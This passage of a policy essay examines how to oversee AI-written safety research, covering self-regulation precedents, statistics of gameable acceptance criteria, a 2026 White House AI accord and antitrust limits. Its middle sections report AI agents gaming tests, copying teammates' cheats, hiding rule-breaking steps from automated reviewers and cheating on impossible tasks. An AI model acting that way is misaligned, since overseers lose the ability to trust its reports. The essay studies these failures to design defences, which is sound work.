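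In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. An issuer could no longer make payment depend on a good rating, but it could still choose a different agency next time. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, by contrast, the regulator had all the power it needed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities found that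 the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it properly, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, as strong a sanction as a regulator can have, but it didn't know it had a reason to. Mark Thomas's proposal for licensed safety officers at AI developers carries a similar risk. The developer would pay the officer who signed off on its agents' research, and the supervising agency would rely mostly on what that officer chose to pass on. The portable licence and the direct line to the SRO's board would reduce that risk.

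In offshore oil, the American Petroleum Institute both lobbies for oil companies and writes technical standards for drilling, many of which the Interior Department had adopted into its own rules. The institute also launched an environmental code in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. The presidential commission that investigated mainly blamed the management of BP and its contractors. But it also concluded that lobbying had compromised the institute as a standard-setter, and that its standards had fallen to a level almost every operator could easily meet. Because the government relied on those standards, federal regulation was weaker too.

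The commission still wanted the industry to have its own safety body, separate from the lobbyists. The companies set one up in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, so its conflict of interest is milder. But a regulator that copied the Forum's guidance on AI-generated research into a binding rule because it had no alternative would repeat the Interior Department's mistake. The regulator would need enough expertise of its own to notice if the guidance was too lax.

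### A threat that reaches each company

The chemical industry did face an outside threat in 1989. Public anger over Bhopal could have led to harsh new laws, and Responsible Care was partly an attempt to prevent them. But such laws would have applied to clean and dirty firms alike, so each firm could leave the hard work to the others. In Gujarat, the regulator threatened individual plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a particular reactor.

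A warning that Congress might regulate AI is a threat of the first kind. It gives developers a reason to found a consortium, but it gives each developer little reason to delay a launch while someone reruns its agents' experiments. A rule against citing results that have failed a rerun would affect only the developer whose result failed, and would do so when that developer most wanted the result.

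A successful consortium might also give its members less reason to care about one another's conduct. Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry formed its self-regulatory body, an accident at one firm did less harm to the others. This is some evidence that self-regulation reassured outsiders, but it also gave each firm less reason to worry about the worst plant in the industry. If membership of the Forum reassured the public in the same way, a scandal over one developer's AI-written research would put less pressure on the other members to improve theirs.

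### Who pays the auditor

The auditor safeguards in the House draft for a Great American AI Act resemble those that Gujarat had for more than a decade without success. ARI's blueprint, with its pooled fees and public examiners, is closer to Gujarat's reformed system.

Repeating one result in five would be feasible for small experiments. For the ten-failure experiment, it would take about 160 machine-hours. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a few organisations could audit a frontier developer. If there were three, each would expect to audit the same client again soon, and might go easy on it to keep relations pleasant.

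Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a trusted second measurement. Engineers can return to a chimney with the same instrument, and an examiner can run the safety filter on fresh requests. Even then, honest auditors would sometimes disagree by chance. If a filter really misses 1 dangerous request in 2,000, an auditor who runs 3,000 trials has a 22% chance of seeing no misses, while a second examiner who runs another 3,000 has a 78% chance of seeing at least one. A fair bonus would have to average over many audits, as Gujarat's did. There may be no second measurement for a judgement about what today's honesty test implies for a stronger model, and paying auditors to agree with one another would reward them even for sharing the same mistake.

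### Results that outsiders can see

Without the federal emissions reports, nobody outside the industry could have shown that Responsible Care's members did no better than other firms. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. According to the industry's own figures, in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. Nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. The figures don't include a comparison with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of these changes is due to the programme.

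AI-generated safety work has no equivalent of the emissions reports. A useful minimum would be for each developer to publish how many AI-written results it relied on in release decisions, how many of those an independent party reran, and how many failed. These counts would reveal little about the developer's methods.

Failure rates estimated from reruns would be rough at first. If 3 of 40 reruns failed, the true failure rate could lie anywhere between about 2% and 20%. To have a good chance of telling a developer with a 5% failure rate from one with 10%, an outside body would need about 430 reruns from each. Economists could study Responsible Care because they had data on thousands of plants, many of them outside the programme. There are only half a dozen frontier developers, most of them already in the Forum, so researchers will need the individual results and not just a summary for each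 company.

### The power to expel

Responsible Care's critics often mention that it never expelled a member. Nash reports that some firms resigned under pressure to improve, so peer pressure had some effect, but a firm that resigned could go on polluting as before. A developer that left the Forum could likewise release its next model immediately, whereas a brokerage that FINRA expels may have to close.

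Competition law also limits what a voluntary body can do to a member. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that courts will not accept a scheme "designed to exclude innovative rivals" as self-regulation. He recommended clear and fair procedures. If five developers voted to reject a sixth developer's safety research a week before a launch, the sixth would have a plausible lawsuit, even if the research was bad. King and Lenox suggest leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge and have no product to protect. For AI-generated research, these could be government laboratory staff or a panel of academics with access to the logs.

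Such a panel would seldom need to expel anyone. It could refuse a single result, announce the refusal, and require new trials written by someone else. But the developer must not be able to escape the ruling by resigning from the body. A statute could prevent that, and so might a government customer or an insurer that refused to deal with non-members.

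## Can a criterion for AI-generated safety work resist gaming?

A body that can refuse a result still needs a criterion that bad work fails. How hard it is to write one depends largely on how easy the work is to check. A computer can check a formal proof completely, and a second team can repeat an experiment at some expense. Nobody can test an argument about a more capable model against that model until it exists. The best evidence on gaming comes from research done by AI systems rather than from the vetting of models, though only some of that research is safety work and much of it is mathematics or ordinary machine learning.

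### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

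Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof-checking language Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all three failed through the same error and most of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on about 9% of them. The other 91% don't matter for a proved theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the model made.

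The exception is a bug in the checker itself. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could let it accept a false proof, and agents that try enough proofs might find another. Running each proof through a second checker, written by different people, would remove much of that risk.

Where a criterion can require a formal proof, it matters much less who applies it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a result wherever it appeared. A developer could likewise accept a rival's proof without trusting the rival or any association they both belonged to.

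### Proving the wrong theorem

As with the proofs about Signal's code, people still have to judge whether the definitions and the theorem are the right ones.

Xena's example of the difficulty is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it has no valid proof.

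Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that slip immediately. Agents under pressure to pass a criterion are more likely to make the opposite error and write a statement that is too easy to prove. The theorem "the filter blocks every request on the list of dangerous requests" is true if the list is empty. It is also true, less obviously, if the agents compiled the list from requests that the filter already blocked.

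In a milder case, OpenAI's release included 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results. However, a criterion that required only machine-checked code would have passed all of these papers, about 13% of the total.

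A formal proof may also fail to match its written explanation. AI systems often translate an argument from ordinary language into Lean, and may change it to get something the checker accepts. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The formal result still holds, but it is no evidence for the written argument. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, though a careful reader can still compare a particular statement with its translation. A committee deciding on a release will read the prose, so a criterion should require someone to make that comparison.

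Checking the definitions behind a formal proof can be slow. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the theorem's Lean statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post describes meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Even running the checker can be expensive. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An external auditor would need a budget for this, or would have to use the developer's machines.

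Agents could prove that no request reaches the model without passing through the safety filter, or that a malformed request can't crash the filter. Engineers know how to state both properties, and both are worth having. The agents couldn't prove that the filter recognises dangerous requests, because nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous". Even for the properties they can prove, someone other than the agents should write the statement to be proved before they begin.

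### A hundred filters

For experiments, unlike proofs, the number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a filter really misses 1 dangerous request in 500, twice the permitted rate. Its chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss is

0.998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%

which looks like a strict test. But if an AI system builds 100 such filters and reports any that pass, the chance of at least one false pass is

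1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

This can happen without anyone lying. The number of attempts is also realistic, since Chen and colleagues' agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each alignment failure.

Several rules would help, each with different drawbacks. In the table, a bad filter misses 1 request in 500 and a good one misses 1 in 10,000.

| Rule | Chance of a false pass from 100 bad filters | Chance that a good filter passes |
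|---|---|---|
| Accept any filter with 3,000 clean trials | 22% | 74% |
| Test only one filter, named in advance | 0.25% | 74% |
| Give every filter that passes another 3,000 fresh trials | 0.06% | 55% |
| Demand 7,600 clean trials, because the log shows 100 attempts | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Allow up to three misses in 7,750 trials | 1.4% | 99% |

The 7,600 comes from dividing the permitted error among the logged attempts. If the rule-setter tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly passing any filter at the 1-in-1,000 limit, and the log lists 100 attempts, each attempt is allowed a 0.05% chance. The number of clean trials needed is then ln(0.0005) / ln(0.999), or about 7,600. For 1,000 attempts, the number is about 9,900. Because it grows so slowly, disclosing many failures adds relatively little to the testing a developer must do, which is a good argument for making the full log compulsory.

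Requiring a perfect score is a poor rule even if nobody cheats, because it fails a quarter of good filters and so gives honest teams a reason to try again. A longer test that allows three misses gives the same 95% confidence about a single filter and almost never fails a good one. The extra trials take little computing power, but they use up more secret requests, which take skill to write.

Registering a filter in advance does little on its own, because a developer could privately test 100 filters and register the one that passed. Someone else therefore has to run the official trials. But registration does stop people from redefining success afterwards. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents' judgement, each agent proposes five cheap experiments and forecasts, before running any, whether each will meet a registered threshold. A filter's developer could similarly commit to the miss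 rate, the number of trials and the definition of a miss.

Developers haven't reported their attempts consistently. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *First Proof submissions*, an account of its entries for a mathematics challenge, that for some problems it was presenting the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. When OpenAI released ten new proofs that summer, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. By October, OpenAI was giving that number as 4,000. Such omissions mainly hide the cost of producing proofs, but could hide a false pass in a filter test.

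The system that runs the experiments should produce the log, since an agent that cheats may also leave things out. The agents' own notes are still worth reading. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four incidents of gaming. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before the operator found it in the scores. Four incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but reading the notes takes little effort.

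### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can design experiments that are both good and honest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems from AI research, including how to make a model withstand adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each problem served as the baseline.

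Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's run.

To limit gaming, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the final test secret and showed the models only their scores on a separate validation set. After each run, an AI auditor checked the complete logs for cheating. It flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models, but as many as 10% of those from one weaker model. The most common violation was training on the validation set. The researchers give part of the credit to careful prompts and to tasks that left little room for cheating.

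Honest mistakes were more of a problem. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The same habit would mislead a team comparing two filters. Two equally good filters that missed seven requests between them would split those misses 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, but after a single run with a 5–2 split, the filter with two misses would look much better. A criterion can fix this fairly easily by requiring repeat runs and a report of how much the results vary.

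The harder limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four of these problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. The models then had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real scores poorly. Safety researchers seldom have a reliable score, so letting agents choose the measure is risky even if they aren't trying to game it.

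### Cheating that spreads

Agents behave much worse when the only way to pass is to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what each agent knew about its teammates' work.

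Merely announcing an acceptance criterion may prompt agents to game it. Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to the sentence about acceptance. Among single agents who read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't read it.

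Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not yet labelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

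The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open models, though most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

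Other limits make the results less alarming. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The habit also faded. Within one conversation, seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

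Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is labeled. For the filter, this means the agents could know the permitted miss rate but should never see the trials used to decide whether they have met it.

Vaid's experiments also complicate the case for full logs. An auditor needs to see every failed or dishonest attempt, but an agent that reads the same log may copy the cheats. It is probably safest to keep a complete log for auditors and a separate one, without the rejected work, for agents, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. A consortium that warned its members about a new trick would have a similar problem if the warning ended up in their training data. In Vaid's experiments, even an unlabelled code snippet raised cheating among single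 agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

An unattainable standard is also dangerous because it may push agents to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite a company test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. A rule-setter would create another impossible task if it demanded a miss rate of 1 in a million from filters that could manage only 1 in 5,000. Agents need a way to report that they can't meet the criterion, and their developer needs a reason to welcome the report. Punishing agents for cheating isn't a reliable substitute, since earlier research found that penalties can teach models to hide their cheating.

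### Errors that nobody caught

In the ten-failure experiment, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, or about 38. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark that would score them, and some hid a rule-breaking step so that an automated reviewer would approve the method. The 2.4% includes only the cases that the monitoring caught. A rule-setter most needs to know how many errors reviewers miss, but no study of automated alignment research seems to have measured this.

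Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same method can estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same batch of AI-written research. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer's 20 errors are also about half of the total. The estimated total is therefore 40, of which the reviewers found 35 and missed five.

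The method underestimates the number of errors if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If both used the same AI model, and the batch contained another 20 errors that this model never detects, the estimate would still be 40. Planting known errors, as a visiting team of peers could do, has a related weakness, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Selecting the best result can also mislead reviewers, even when every result is reported honestly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 scores is inflated, because it is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of two points, the winner would appear about five points better than it was.

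Their experiment guarded against this in several ways. The agents competed on several benchmarks, and when agents optimised against only one, their results didn't carry over to other tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leaders, then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. A criterion for filters could use all of these safeguards, for example by requiring a low miss rate on each of several kinds of attack rather than a low average.

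### Arguments about future systems

Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to infer its behaviour from substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. They can't determine what an honesty test on today's model implies about its successor by using a proof checker or rerunning the test.

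Expert agreement, a natural fallback, has a mixed record. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to drop it in the early twentieth century.

Expert opinion is nonetheless the standard in use. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research by comparing their choices on 92 pairs of proposals with those of experienced safety researchers. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, says that human judgement has to be the standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of progress, but it would be a weak acceptance criterion. Agents trained to match the experts would learn their mistakes along with their good sense, and 92 pairs are too few to distinguish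 with much confidence between a judge that is right 60% of the time and one that guesses at random.

A criterion can still expose the common flaw of counting the same evidence several times. Suppose that each of three honesty tests wrongly clears a deceptive model 10% of the time. If the tests were independent, all three would clear it only 0.1% of the time. But if all three used the same AI judge, and a blind spot in that judge caused half of each test's errors, they would all clear it at least 5% of the time. A rule-setter could require every safety argument to list the models, data and assumptions that its pieces of evidence share.

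A consortium could also ask for predictions. If agents argue that a method will keep the next model honest, they can register the scores they expect before anyone trains that model. Their argument would lose credibility if the predictions were often wrong. Accurate predictions would be less informative, because the most important prediction concerns the first model capable of defeating the method, and no earlier model can test it.

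Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents reliable at such judgements. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Existing versions of the second approach have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error. For now, a rule-setter could demand clear arguments of this kind but couldn't certify them as correct, so it might reasonably refuse to let a release depend on one alone.

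### Who should write the criteria

Developers have watched their own agents cheat, and their rules reflect this. Chen and colleagues banned benchmark data in any form and had a second monitor reject any method whose description differed from its code in an important way. A legislator without that experience would be unlikely to think of such rules.

But developers are no longer the only ones who know a good deal about how agents do research and how they cheat. Vaid works at Harvard Business School and accessed the commercial models through the same interfaces that customers use. *TasteVal* comes from a small research organisation outside the leading developers. Outsiders still can't examine unreleased models or read a company's internal logs unless someone compels or persuades the company to allow it.

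Insiders and outsiders also rely on the same few AI models. Chen and colleagues' agents and the monitors that approved their work all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor in *TasteVal* ran on Opus 5.5, one of the models it cleared. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every submission the auditor flagged, so they could correct a false accusation but not any cheating it missed. Vaid's AI readers took the useful step of examining a random 10% of the work that hadn't raised suspicion.

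A reviewer can still catch cheating by agents that use the same model. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer and the agents used the same OpenAI model, and the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Those cheats were fairly plain in the code, however, and a shared blind spot should matter more for the subtle mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The wish to pass is harder to design around, because it can influence choices between defensible options. For example, the filter might let nothing dangerous through in 3,000 trials except three partial answers of uncertain use to an attacker. The developer can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 if those answers count as blocked, but only below about 1 in 390 if they count as misses. An honest engineer with a launch next week would probably find reasons to count them as blocked.

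Developers should therefore list the known tricks and propose the test methods, while people with no stake in the release decide what counts as a miss and run the trials. Those people could come from a government laboratory or the independent staff of an SRO. A consortium of developers would have more difficulty providing them, since all its members want their own releases to pass.

Whoever drafts a criterion should also try to break it. Jaffe and Sherburn had people and AI systems attack each of their problems before using it. A rule-setter could give agents a draft criterion and a filter it knows is bad, and reward them for getting the filter accepted. If they succeeded, the draft would need more work. The rule-setter would have to repeat the test with each stronger model, because it may be able to game a criterion that earlier models could not.

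## Can rival developers agree on one standard?

Neutral judges can hold every developer to the same criterion only if the developers, or someone with authority over them, have settled on one. In 2026 the leading American developers signed a joint pact and set dates for carrying it out, but each company is still writing its own standard. The pact is about controlling AI models, and its reported terms include nothing about research written by AI systems, though developers will increasingly use such research to show that their controls work.

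### The White House accord

Late on September 29, Trump posted the self-policing pact he had previewed that afternoon. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

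1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company tries to ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
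4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord's text came together in about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner for China's president. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

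Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI and Nvidia don't, so only four companies are in both groups. Getting xAI to sign was still an achievement, since it had stayed out of the Forum for three years.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The text leaves room for later laws, which the signatories and some officials interpret differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*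 (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

### Dates, and six separate standards

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

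On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
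| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord's pledges are voluntary, but its dates make them easier to enforce through public embarrassment, because reporters can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, however, and companies pledge only to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

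The word "internal" in the fourth row matters most, because it means there could be six minimum standards by the end of January, each written by the company that has to meet it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor with that task could approve a weak standard. The company will also have chosen the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

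For the filter, one developer might require a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, measured on fresh trials that outsiders wrote. Another might accept 1 in 100 on trials that its own agents wrote. Both could pass their audits, and a headline that all six companies had met their standards would be true.

An attacker will look for the weakest filter. Suppose the attacker sends one dangerous request to all six developers, and their filters fail independently. If every filter misses 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one lets the request through is

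1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.6%

If one of the six misses 1 in 100 instead, the chance rises to about 1.5%. One lenient developer would more than double the risk, and the other five could do almost nothing about it by improving their own filters.

The standard would depend on how many companies must agree to it. Suppose the highest miss rates the six would choose for themselves are 1 in 5,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100, and each votes against anything stricter than its own choice. If the vote must be unanimous, the standard will be 1 in 100. If four votes are enough, it could be 1 in 1,000, but two companies would then be bound against their will, and they could leave a voluntary body.

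The developers' leaders seem to want more uniform standards. Axios noted in July that Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had each published similar prescriptions within five weeks. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous behaviour in its models, called for industry-wide standards that same month. In September, OpenAI confirmed the plan for a FINRA-style body with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But a shared body would first have to choose what to measure.

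### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity is one measure developers could use to agree on how capable a model may become before its developer has to show that stronger safeguards are in place.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a text of N tokens

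perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. If it instead gave four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity would be about 2.8. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

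Loss could be a sensible yardstick. Developers already track it while they train a base model, which is the model before they teach it to follow instructions or carry out tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once models get every question right, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also forecast loss fairly well from the planned amount of data and computing power, so a limit could take effect before a model is built.

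But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After training a base model, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers that reached the limit would then have a reason to spend more on progress that perplexity doesn't measure.

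A developer near a limit could also game it by making its model look worse. It could leave out training data that resembles the test text, or change how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 on the same 1,000-character passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If the other splits it into 200, its perplexity is e²·⁵ ≈ 12.2. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens prevents this, but finding a suitable test text is harder. A developer can't readily give rivals its private code or documents, and any text it published would soon end up in their training data. An outside body would have to keep a secret text and run every model on it.

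Perplexity also has another problem as a measure of how far a model exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted the next token better than people did, though it isn't considered superhuman at other tasks. Perplexity might still rank models by ability, but developers would need a different test to separate human from superhuman performance.

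Perplexity therefore shouldn't be the only measure, though it could be a useful early warning alongside tests of what models can do. Any single measure would also favour some companies. For example, a developer that gained most from pretraining would reach a perplexity limit before one that gained most from reinforcement learning. Rule-setters should assume that developers will notice how each measure affects them.

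*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would take the choice away from the companies. Federal science, defence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. This would avoid reducing everything to one number, but the agencies would have the same trouble choosing tests that developers couldn't game.

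Developers might find it easier to agree on a standard for AI-generated safety work if they started with methods and set limits later. They could agree on what counts as an attempt, what a log must contain and how a second team reruns an experiment, even if they hadn't yet agreed that 1 in 1,000 is the right miss rate. Common methods would at least let an outsider compare six different limits.

### What competition law allows

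The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others, usually including technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason.

A shared method for evaluating a filter should be fairly safe under that test. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain perplexity is riskier, because competitors would be limiting what they make and when they sell it. A court could see that as companies agreeing to hold back better products so that none of them had to spend more to keep up.

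Rival developers may not be able to defend an agreement under antitrust law just by saying it is about safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let an association defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would do better to argue that a standard helps customers compare products, or makes possible a product that customers can trust.

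Companies can also use standard-setting to hurt a rival. Hydrolevel, the small company in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The device had a built-in time delay. An executive at the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The executive helped draft an inquiry about time delays, and the committee's chairman replied on the society's letterhead, casting doubt on their safety. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

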